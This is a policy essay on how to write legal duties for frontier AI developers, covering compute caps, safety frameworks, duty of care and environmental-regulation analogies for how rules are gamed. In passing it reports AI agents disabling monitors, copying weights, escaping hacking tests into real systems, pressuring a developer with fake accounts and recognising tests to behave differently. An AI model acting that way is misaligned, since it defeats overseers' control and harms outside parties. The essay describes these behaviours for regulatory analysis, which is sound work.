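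Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, and independent evaluators would verify the reports (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The categories are risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. It could also require a minimum share of computing power for risk mitigation. Before taking such steps, it would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options.

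*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which is separate from the bill, gives the fullest account of how to measure a compute share. It proposes that a company log every job on its chips in chip-hours, with details such as who started it and what data it used. Because newer chips do more work per hour, the company converts all the hours to one standard chip. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and an outside auditor checks the result. In the paper's example of a company under no restrictions, 64 percent of computing power goes to research on capabilities. Another 2 percent serves customers whose conversations the company later uses for training, so the total that counts is 66 percent.

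A cap on the share of chips used for capabilities lets their number grow as a company adds chips. Suppose that company has the equivalent of 1 million standard chips, so 660,000 of them are used for capabilities. A 20 percent cap would cut this to 200,000, but if the company expanded to 3.3 million chips, 20 percent would be 660,000 again. That expansion would take about 21 months if the fleet doubled every year. The emergency services office would therefore have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the number constant, which is one reason for a quarterly review.

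None of the environmental methods gives an obvious figure for the cap. No group of exemplary AI companies has shown what a safe share is. In another version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. This approach is closest to the river method, since it depends on how much change society can absorb in a given time. A state can measure the oxygen in a river, but nobody has a comparable measure of how fast institutions can adapt.

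In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to connect compute shares to risk by modeling a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51 percent. If the assumed chance is 25 percent, the same policy cuts it to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

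If that held in practice, SB 27's minimum share for risk mitigation would matter much more than its cap. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and the result also depends on how much safety research achieves per unit of computing power, which nobody knows well. A drafter could use the model to see which assumptions favour a cap and which favour a minimum, but not to establish that 15 percent is right and 25 percent is wrong.

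Critics have mostly objected to the metric rather than the aim. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional compute caps. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) grants that limits on inputs such as computing power are easy to measure and agree on, but writes that they "seem fairly easy to game". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block companies from using risky new models internally than shift computing power between uses.

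Dean and Larsen also admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely. They count any work that improves a model's abilities, including, for example, a technique for following instructions more reliably that might make the model both safer and more useful. This prevents companies from relabelling some capabilities research as safety research, but a cap would then restrict some safety work too. They think that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies are determined to evade it, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a reported share of 15 percent could really be 21 percent.

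So a 15 percent cap would be much less precise than it looks, both in how the share is measured and in how it relates to risk. EPA's practice suggests a partial remedy. A large training run can push one month's share up for ordinary reasons, so the law could set one limit on the average over several months and a higher one for any single month. The margins should reflect how much audited figures vary, so regulators would need to collect reports for a while before enforcing the cap. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly all restrictions on the inputs to AI research, including delays on internal use, need such reports anyway, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

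Supporters of a cap also argue that the alternatives are weak. One would require each developer to make a convincing case that its model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, replies that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a dangerously capable model, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to approve. Auditors who count chip-hours also face disagreements, but narrower ones. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. SB 27 includes both a cap, which slows research immediately, and a waiting period, which has more lasting effects.

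Unusually, the bill would in effect let an emergency agency choose how fast the leading companies may advance. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but would not have a year earlier, because he feared officials would carry it out poorly or too aggressively. Companies could challenge the findings the bill requires, but findings are only useful if the statute states what the agency has to find. Congress gave EPA a figure of one in a million to work towards. California's legislators could at least specify the harm they want to prevent and how confident the agency must be before it tightens or relaxes the cap.

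The complaint that companies have no reason to improve beyond the limit also applies differently to a compute cap. A sewage plant that stays just under its limit does no further damage, but an AI developer held to 15 percent has a strong reason to get more out of every chip-hour it spends on capabilities. As its research becomes more efficient, a given percentage slows it down less. The minimum share for risk mitigation has the opposite flaw, since a company can satisfy it with expensive safety research that achieves little. The agency would need to look at what the research produces, as well as the percentages, before deciding whether to change either number.

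## Writing a duty where no number works

A drafter who can't justify a number can still require a company to manage a risk and keep evidence of how it did so. Scholars call these process duties management-based regulation. The regulator requires each company to study its own operations, write a plan and follow it, but doesn't prescribe a method, such as a settling tank, or a result, such as 30 milligrams per litre. A duty of care is even less specific, because it also leaves the steps to the company.

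### Six steps and what an inspector can check

Suppose the AI company wants to use its new model internally, as an agent that writes and runs code, before any customer can use it. Under a typical process duty, the company would go through six steps.

Staff first identify hazards, the ways the agent could do harm, such as switching off the software that monitors it, copying its own weights or breaking into a supplier's network. An inspector can check that the list covers every hazard the law names and compare it with other companies' lists. If four out of five developers list tampering with monitoring, the fifth should have a reason for leaving it out. Hazards that nobody has thought of are harder to check for. A company can commit to looking for them, but Stelling and colleagues found almost no such commitments when they scored twelve companies' safety frameworks.

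The company then writes a plan that connects test results to safeguards. For example, if the agent disables its monitor in any of 200 trials, it may run only on machines without internet access. The inspector can ask which result would force the company to act. If the company promises only "appropriate" measures, no result would. Most of the twelve frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and they don't make clear who makes the final decision.

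When the company acts on the plan, it leaves evidence that an inspector can check. If the agent failed its trials in March, network settings will show whether the agent's machines lost internet access in March or in June. The inspector can also ask staff to start the agent and shut it down on the spot.

The fourth step is to keep records. Raw records are much more useful than summaries because an inspector can sample them. If 5 percent of the test records are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one faulty record (1 − 0.95^50).

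An audit is a check by someone who did not do the work. The inspector can see whether the auditor reports to the manager whose work is under review, and what the company did about each finding. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

Finally, the company revises the plan after an incident, a new model or a fixed period. An inspector can compare the old and new versions and ask for the evidence behind each change.

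None of these checks shows how dangerous the agent is. But the process makes someone in the company look for problems before they happen, and if harm follows, the records will show what the company knew.

### How a court decides what was careful

American judges sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if

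B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital network and causes $500 million in damage, and that a better monitor, which would have prevented this, costs $2 million a year. If the chance of such an attack was 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss was $500,000, and the company was not careless to do without the monitor. If it was 1 in 100, the expected loss was $5 million and the company was careless.

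A duty of care still requires a probability estimate, but the court makes it after the attack, when hindsight can make any low figure seem unreasonable. The court's task is easier than a regulator's in one respect, because it has to judge only one safeguard and one path to harm.

Judges can also demand more than an industry's normal practice. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. That precedent matters for frontier AI because a handful of companies set the normal practice and could all be lagging.

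The main drawback is timing. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A judgment could show other developers what the law requires, but only after the attacks, and lawsuits of this size usually take years. The threat of damages also deters too little when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, because a company can't pay more than it has.

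### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

The best evidence that process duties can reduce harm comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 American states required plants that used toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them. Massachusetts, for example, makes large users study where each chemical goes, list ways to use less of it and estimate the cost of each option. A certified planner has to approve the plan, and the plant has to update it every two years, but it doesn't have to carry out any of the options.

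In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared changes in toxic releases at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, only some of which were in states with planning laws. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as cleaner equipment or a recession. Plants under planning laws cut their total releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The difference was around 30 percent, a large effect for a law that required only a plan, but it faded after about six years.

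A likely explanation for the fading is that managers find the easy savings when they write the first plan and have less to find in later ones. Or they may take the exercise seriously once or twice and then copy the old plan. If the savings have run out, the planning duty has worked and something stricter has to replace it, but if managers have stopped trying, more inspections might help.

The figures also come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory, which cover only chemicals used above a certain quantity. A plant that falls below the cut-off for one chemical can seem cleaner than it is, so Bennear examined whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on the same kind of programme, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending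 on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that expects a check may report pollution it used to leave out, so a rise in reported releases can reflect more accurate reporting.

I am cautious about expecting the same effect from AI companies. A factory that wastes less solvent also buys less of it, so a plan to cut waste can pay for itself. Some AI safeguards can also pay for themselves, since customers dislike agents that delete their files. But delaying a release or keeping a model off the internet mostly costs money, so a company that finds these options through planning has less reason to adopt them.

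### Chemical plants under a general duty and a detailed rule

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1990 by adding section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act, which imposes two kinds of obligation on American chemical plants.

The general duty clause covers anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances, in any quantity. Owners must identify the hazards of an accidental release, "design and maintain a safe facility" and limit the damage if one occurs. The clause gives no further detail. To show a violation, EPA often relies on industry codes, such as the refrigeration industry's standards for ammonia, as evidence of what a responsible owner would have done.

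The risk-management rule, which EPA issued in 1996 under section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, imposes a process duty on plants that hold more than a set quantity of any of about 140 listed substances. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for ammonia and 2,500 pounds for chlorine. Each plant must work out how far a gas would spread if its largest tank emptied in ten minutes, and list its accidents over the past five years. Plants in the strictest tier must also redo their hazard analysis every five years, audit their own compliance every three, and begin investigating a serious incident within 48 hours. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, class section 112(r) with the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme, because both are meant to change how a firm manages itself.

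A cold-storage warehouse with 12,000 pounds of ammonia must complete all the paperwork for its tier, and an inspector can fine it for a missing audit. A neighbour with 9,000 pounds doesn't have to do that paperwork, but it must still keep its pipes from leaking. If an inspector finds the pipes corroded, EPA can act under the general duty clause before anyone is hurt.

A list of regulated chemicals can leave out a dangerous one. In 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off its stock of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The depot had filed a risk-management plan for its ammonia tanks, but the plan didn't have to cover ammonium nitrate because it wasn't on EPA's list. The general duty clause can also apply to chemicals that aren't on the list, but it prevents an accident only if the owner takes it seriously or an inspector arrives in time.

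No study of the chemical rule is as good as Bennear's. EPA counted about 150 reportable accidents a year at covered plants from 2004 to 2013, and about 100 a year from 2016 to 2020. The drop is encouraging, but safer equipment and plant closures could account for some of it, and the rule took effect nationwide, so there is no obvious comparison group.

An AI law could use the same combination, with detailed steps for dangers already understood and a general duty for the rest. The general duty should make the developer responsible for its own conduct rather than the state of the world. This would avoid the problem with San Francisco's permit.

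### What a safety framework has to contain

SB 53 requires a large developer in California to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must also describe how the company uses national and international standards, responds to safety incidents, makes sure its staff follow the framework, and reviews its safeguards before a release. It must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes the law's requirements as largely about public reporting.

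Large developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state of California, normally every three months. The Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests, which lets companies be more candid with officials but prevents rival experts from checking their reasoning.

The EU's code of practice specifies more of what a framework must contain. A developer that signs it must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, much as the general duty clause covers chemicals that are not on the list. For each tier of risk, the framework must describe the safeguards the company will apply and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. The company sends the framework to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report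 on each model before release. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

Both sets of requirements let companies decide most of what their frameworks say, so the quality of those frameworks matters. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, from 0 for no mention of a practice to 100 percent for exemplary treatment. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, the Emirati company G42 at 24, Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best treatment of each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

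These marks are low, but the benchmark is demanding and comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The marks also measure only what a company wrote down, so a careful company with a short document scores badly, and a company can score well and then ignore its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the model card it had committed to publish. A company can also earn credit for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything dangerous.

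The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI, where the scorers worked, had also helped write the G42 framework that came third. A regulator that graded frameworks would face the same disputes, with fines at stake. The scores are also somewhat out of date, because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

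In California, violating its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework promises that "senior leaders will consider whether further safeguards are appropriate", the attorney general would have to prove that no senior leader considered the question.

Incident reporting has a similar problem, despite its precise deadlines. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may fall outside both. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), a summary of her new bill AB 1, notes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack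 by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary reports.

### California's vetoed duty of care

California's legislature passed a duty of care for frontier AI in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to "take reasonable care" to implement safeguards to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

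An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe. The change to "reasonable care" mattered because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for centuries, while nobody knew how much evidence would count as assurance.

The bill gave judges some guidance by listing four considerations: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. This tied a duty of care to a process duty. A developer with a thorough protocol would have had good evidence of care, though not a guaranteed defence.

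Opponents argued that "reasonable" has little meaning in an industry with no settled practice. A surgeon accused of negligence can point to textbooks and to what thousands of other surgeons do, whereas an AI developer in 2024 could point to perhaps five competitors, all of them improvising. The objection has some merit, but courts also had to judge early railways and aeroplanes without textbooks, and the bill's four considerations gave courts a starting point for judging AI developers.

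Critics had a more specific worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Because a developer can't recall such a model or supervise what others do with it, they feared the duty would effectively ban the release of the most capable ones. Supporters replied that a developer who knows others can strip out the safeguards should take this into account before release. The two sides disagreed more about whether open release was worth the risk than about the law.

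Supporters also argued that the duty added little, since developers already owe reasonable care under negligence law. That argument makes the bill sound less frightening but also less useful. Its practical additions were to let the attorney general sue and to remove the need for a court to decide first whether a developer owes any duty to people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its coverage threshold rather than its standard of care. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 figure and dropped the duty of care. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue agents, Newsom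 ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, including an emergency "kill switch".

### Who should decide what the duty requires

*Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, makes the strongest academic case for leaving the details to companies. They argue that fixed rules are like guardrails, which help only if someone knows where the road goes, and that AI has too many uses, which change too quickly, for regulators to know this. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable won't stop a model from discriminating if it can learn the same pattern from postcodes. They compare their alternative to a leash, which allows movement as long as someone holds the other end. Firms would have to identify possible harms, test for them, document the results and keep people in charge of oversight.

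One example is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not consistently classify her. No regulator would have thought to write a rule for that exact situation, but an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have suggested more testing at night.

Coglianese and Crum write about AI in general, from film recommendations to cancer screening. Part of their argument is weaker for frontier safety, where a few companies build similar models and worry about a short list of disasters, so it is easier to write one rule that fits them all. Their other points still apply, because developers know more than regulators and the technology keeps changing. They leave room for specific rules, such as one requiring a chatbot to respond with a crisis line when asked for instructions on self-harm. They warn that without continuing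 oversight, firms may produce plans "only in the most pro forma manner".

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting mainly with principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and moving towards rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol, as regulators learn what works. Some requirements can become rules sooner than others. For example, a drafter could already write a firm rule for guarding model weights while leaving the prevention of loss of control as a principle. The paper shares three authors with the proposal on risk thresholds described in the previous section.

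They base their recommendation on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

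Most of the assumptions still look right in late 2026, but Schuett and colleagues recommended flexibility for developers together with close oversight by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. California adopted the flexibility first. Legislators removed the audits from SB 53, so developers got the freedom without much of the supervision that was meant to justify it.

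*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach. The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step and says California should strengthen its ability to evaluate models and should get fuller information about serious incidents.

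This is a persuasive account of SB 53's purpose, but it overstates how much verification the law provides. The state receives documents and incident reports, but has no inspectors who regularly test models or read raw transcripts. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, described earlier, came closer to verification, but they depended on Anthropic's consent.

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Lost Coast Outpost reported that the standards would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards, and that developers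 of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down.

Under SB 53, a developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has done most of what the law requires. A state baseline would close this gap by making the weak framework itself a violation. Officials would still have to write the baseline, and if they copied the companies' current practices, they would set the legal standard at the median score of 18 percent. They could instead start from the best practice on each point, as the American air-toxics law does for plants. That would be more ambitious and would still require only what some company has already put in writing.

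AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, would carry out part of this. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, and state-assigned evaluators would work inside the largest companies. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical incident would include the loss-of-control incidents of the past summer. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill, says it would also lower the coverage threshold to 10^25 operations.

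### One duty in three versions

The incidents of 2026, in which models broke out of hacking tests into real systems, suggest a duty to draft. The vaguest version would be a duty of care:

> A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent a model under test from gaining unauthorised access to any computer system outside the test.

A general duty covers every route out of the test, including ones nobody has discovered, and it won't go out of date. But it doesn't give engineers specific steps to follow. Before an incident, an inspector can offer only an opinion on whether the developer has met the duty, and the developer can disagree.

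A process duty would add steps:

> Before each series of tests, the developer shall record how the model could reach outside systems, which safeguards will prevent this, and which employee is responsible. The developer shall check the safeguards, keep the results for five years, and revise the plan after any failure.

Now the inspector can ask for the record, see whether it predates the test, and speak to the employee it names. The developer can choose safeguards that suit its equipment, but they may be poor ones, because the text requires a check without specifying what the safeguards must withstand.

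The most checkable version specifies the safeguards:

> The developer shall run the tests on a network with no internet connection, and shall confirm this by attempting to connect within the 24 hours before each series of tests. It shall log every command the model issues. A person with authority to stop the test shall be able to do so within five minutes. The developer may use another method if it first files evidence that the method is at least as protective.

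An inspector can verify almost all of this in an afternoon. If the attempted connection succeeds, the engineers will discover the gap before the model uses it. But the five-minute figure is a guess, and a fast agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The text also doesn't cover a model that leaves harmful code in its results, which an employee later copies to a connected machine.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, described earlier, shows how the versions differ. If the law had bound the testers, the checkable version would have banned the test unless they had filed evidence for another method, and the public might never have learned how the model behaves when it can reach real targets. The process version would have allowed the test as long as they recorded the danger, named safeguards and checked them. Under the duty of care, a court could have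 asked whether the knowledge was worth the risk to outsiders, and whether the testers should have watched more closely. Those are the most sensible questions, but the software developer whom the model pressured with fake accounts would have had to wait a long time for a court to answer them.

| Version | What the developer knows in advance | What an inspector can check | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
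| Duty of care | That it must be careful | Little until something goes wrong | Preventing the first incident |
| Process duty | Which steps to take, but not how well | Dates, records, names, whether staff followed the plan | A thorough plan with weak safeguards |
| Specified safeguards | Almost exactly what to do | Connections, logs, a timed shutdown | New escape routes and unusual but useful tests |

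A statute could combine all three, applying the specified safeguards to routine tests, the process duty to unusual ones, and the duty of care to whatever the other two miss. It should then settle whether a developer that followed the specified safeguards can still be liable for carelessness. Under the Clean Water Act, a plant that complies with its permit has generally complied with the act. That rule is fair to a sewage plant, whose permit covers well-known pollutants. An AI developer with the same protection would have no legal reason to fix an escape route that it had noticed but legislators had not. In negligence law, compliance with a statute usually counts in a defendant's favour without deciding the case, which suits a technology whose dangers are still being discovered.

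## Checking how each kind of obligation can be gamed

A company can prepare for anything an inspector checks. The preparation may reduce the risk, but if it improves only what the inspector sees, it is gaming. Some gaming is fraud, but much of it doesn't break any rules.

Companies under a numeric limit can manipulate the test, its timing, its location or the number of samples. If the law covers only companies above a certain size, they can also stay small enough to avoid it. Economists have found all of these practices under environmental law, often by comparing the official readings with other data that nobody had much reason to falsify.

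### A test the car could recognise

Before selling a new model, a car maker has to show that its nitrogen oxide emissions stay within a limit. Regulators used to rely on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

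Researchers at West Virginia University reported the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions in 2014, after driving some of the cars with portable instruments on board. Better laboratory instruments would not have exposed the fraud, because the laboratory readings were accurate.

Other companies had the same problem as Volkswagen. *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture* reports that European diesels exceeded their limits on the road by a median of 266 percent, while petrol cars stayed within theirs. Most of the gap between laboratory and road results remained when the researchers compared emissions under similar driving conditions. They concluded that the weaknesses of the laboratory test, which many people had blamed for being too gentle, could not explain much of the excess and that improper defeat strategies probably did.

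ICCT, a clean-transport research group, reports in *Reassessing NOx Emissions from Diesel Cars* (2023) that about 42 percent of 1,400 official tests of European diesels showed extreme emissions, which it considers a near-certain sign of a prohibited device. For a long time, emissions from new diesels rose as the limits became stricter, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025). European legislators kept lowering the limits, but the problem was how regulators measured emissions.

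AI models may recognise a test and behave differently during it, whether or not their developers intended this. Developers can also train models to do well on known tests, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, though the leading models showed little sign of this.

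Companies want high scores on arithmetic tests but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A safeguard tuned to published questions can pass those easily and still fail on unpublished ones. Cotra raised the same problem about alignment tests.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

To save money, EPA lets many of its monitors of airborne particles run only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used data from a satellite that passes over every day to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. Across 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, the air contained 1.6 percent more particles on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7 percent when the previous month's reading had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

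Weather can't explain this pattern, because weather doesn't follow a six-day calendar. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly used the same six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When EPA retired a one-in-six-day monitor, the gap around it closed.

If a 7 percent gap lasted all year, a county with 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on unmonitored days would record about 14.5 on monitored ones. It would meet an annual limit of 15, even though its true average would be about 15.3.

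Local governments probably played a part in the gaming, since they see the readings in time to act on them and face the penalties if a county fails. Most factories don't see the readings in time, so they probably didn't act alone. Zou found that local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue an air-quality alert, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Issuing such an alert involves no false statement and may even help people with asthma.

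Some air-quality monitors also seem to sample less often when local governments issue alerts forecasting bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou's *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, it found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. The pattern is suspicious, but it does not show who switched off a particular monitor or why.

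An AI developer usually schedules its model's main test itself, shortly before release, and may change the model, the safeguards or the tools around them afterwards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. That can happen without any gaming, but a company could also easily game the test by running it with the strictest safeguards on, then loosening them the following month when customers complain about refusals.

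### Upstream of the monitor

In 2003 China's central government began linking local officials' promotions to water-quality readings from monitoring stations on the main rivers. A station detects only pollution from upstream, so officials had a strong reason to clean up factories just upstream of it and little reason to regulate those just downstream.

*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compared factories just upstream and just downstream of 161 water-quality monitoring stations. The upstream factories emitted over 57 percent less oxygen-demanding waste than the downstream ones. They were also about 24 percent less productive, because they had spent money on clean-up equipment that added nothing to output. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries, and it was much smaller or absent where the local leader had no prospect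 of promotion. It was limited to the last few kilometres above a station, because pollution from further upstream mostly disperses before reaching it.

The emissions figures came from a government survey. The law barred officials from using the survey to punish anyone, so factories had little reason to lie. Drafters of AI rules could similarly have developers report near misses to a body that can't fine them. Developers might then be more candid, though the regulator would need other evidence to bring a case.

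He and colleagues also found a larger gap around automated stations than around manual ones. They think officials had been doctoring some of the manual readings. Automation made that harder, so officials had to clean up real pollution. But the stations were still in the same places, and officials cleaned up where the stations would detect it. Even so, according to Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), a new automatic station cut waste-water emissions from the counties upstream by 22 percent.

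For an AI company, the closest equivalent of the stretch above the monitor is the product that customers and outside researchers can test. It is harder for outsiders to see how the company itself uses a more capable model in the months before release. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if no outsider ever uses it, and they want audits to cover internal use. Nobody has measured whether companies apply weaker safeguards internally. An outsider would need the company's records to do so, whereas Zou could use satellite data without polluters' permission.

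### Extra samples and missing ones

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a public ranking that AI companies advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised a company's best score by about 100 points, enough to raise its share of votes against an equally rated opponent from 50 percent to about 64 percent.

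Part of such a gain can be real, since the version a company picks as the best of ten may well be a better model. To separate luck from quality, the researchers entered several versions on the live site. They found that multiple entries gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

The same trick would weaken a legal limit, such as the earlier hypothetical one of 9 cheats in 500 runs, or 1.8 percent. A model whose true cheating rate is 2.5 percent should fail, but it has about a 20 percent chance of passing by luck. If its developer can run the whole test ten times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent.

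Water suppliers have found an advantage in diluting bad test results with extra samples instead of hiding them. They test tap water for coliforms, a group of bacteria that can indicate contamination. Under the federal rule in force until 2016, reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2024), a supplier that took at least 40 samples a month complied if no more than 5 percent were positive. A supplier with 3 positives in 40 samples, or 7.5 percent, was in violation. If it took another 20 samples and all were clean, its rate fell to exactly 5 percent and it complied. A supplier that took fewer than 40 samples was allowed only one positive. If it had 2 positives in 10 samples, it could comply by taking 30 more, all clean, because the 5 percent limit then applied.

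In *Sampling out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead used monthly records from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003. They found that the systems most likely to take extra samples were those with the best chance of avoiding a violation by doing so. If every system had taken only the required number of samples, there would have been a significant number of additional violations. This kind of gaming is hard to condemn in a particular case, because a careful supplier also tests more after finding bacteria.

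EPA has since replaced the coliform limit. Going over 5 percent now triggers an assessment of what went wrong, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Coliform treatment technique triggers and assessment requirements* (2022). A supplier can still dilute its results to stay under 5 percent, but this now avoids an assessment rather than a violation. The enforceable limit applies to *E. coli*, a more reliable sign of faecal contamination. According to the State of Oregon's *EPA Revised Total Coliform Rule*, a supplier can also violate this limit by failing to take a required repeat sample, so it can't avoid a violation by skipping that sample.

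### Staying under 2,500 pigs

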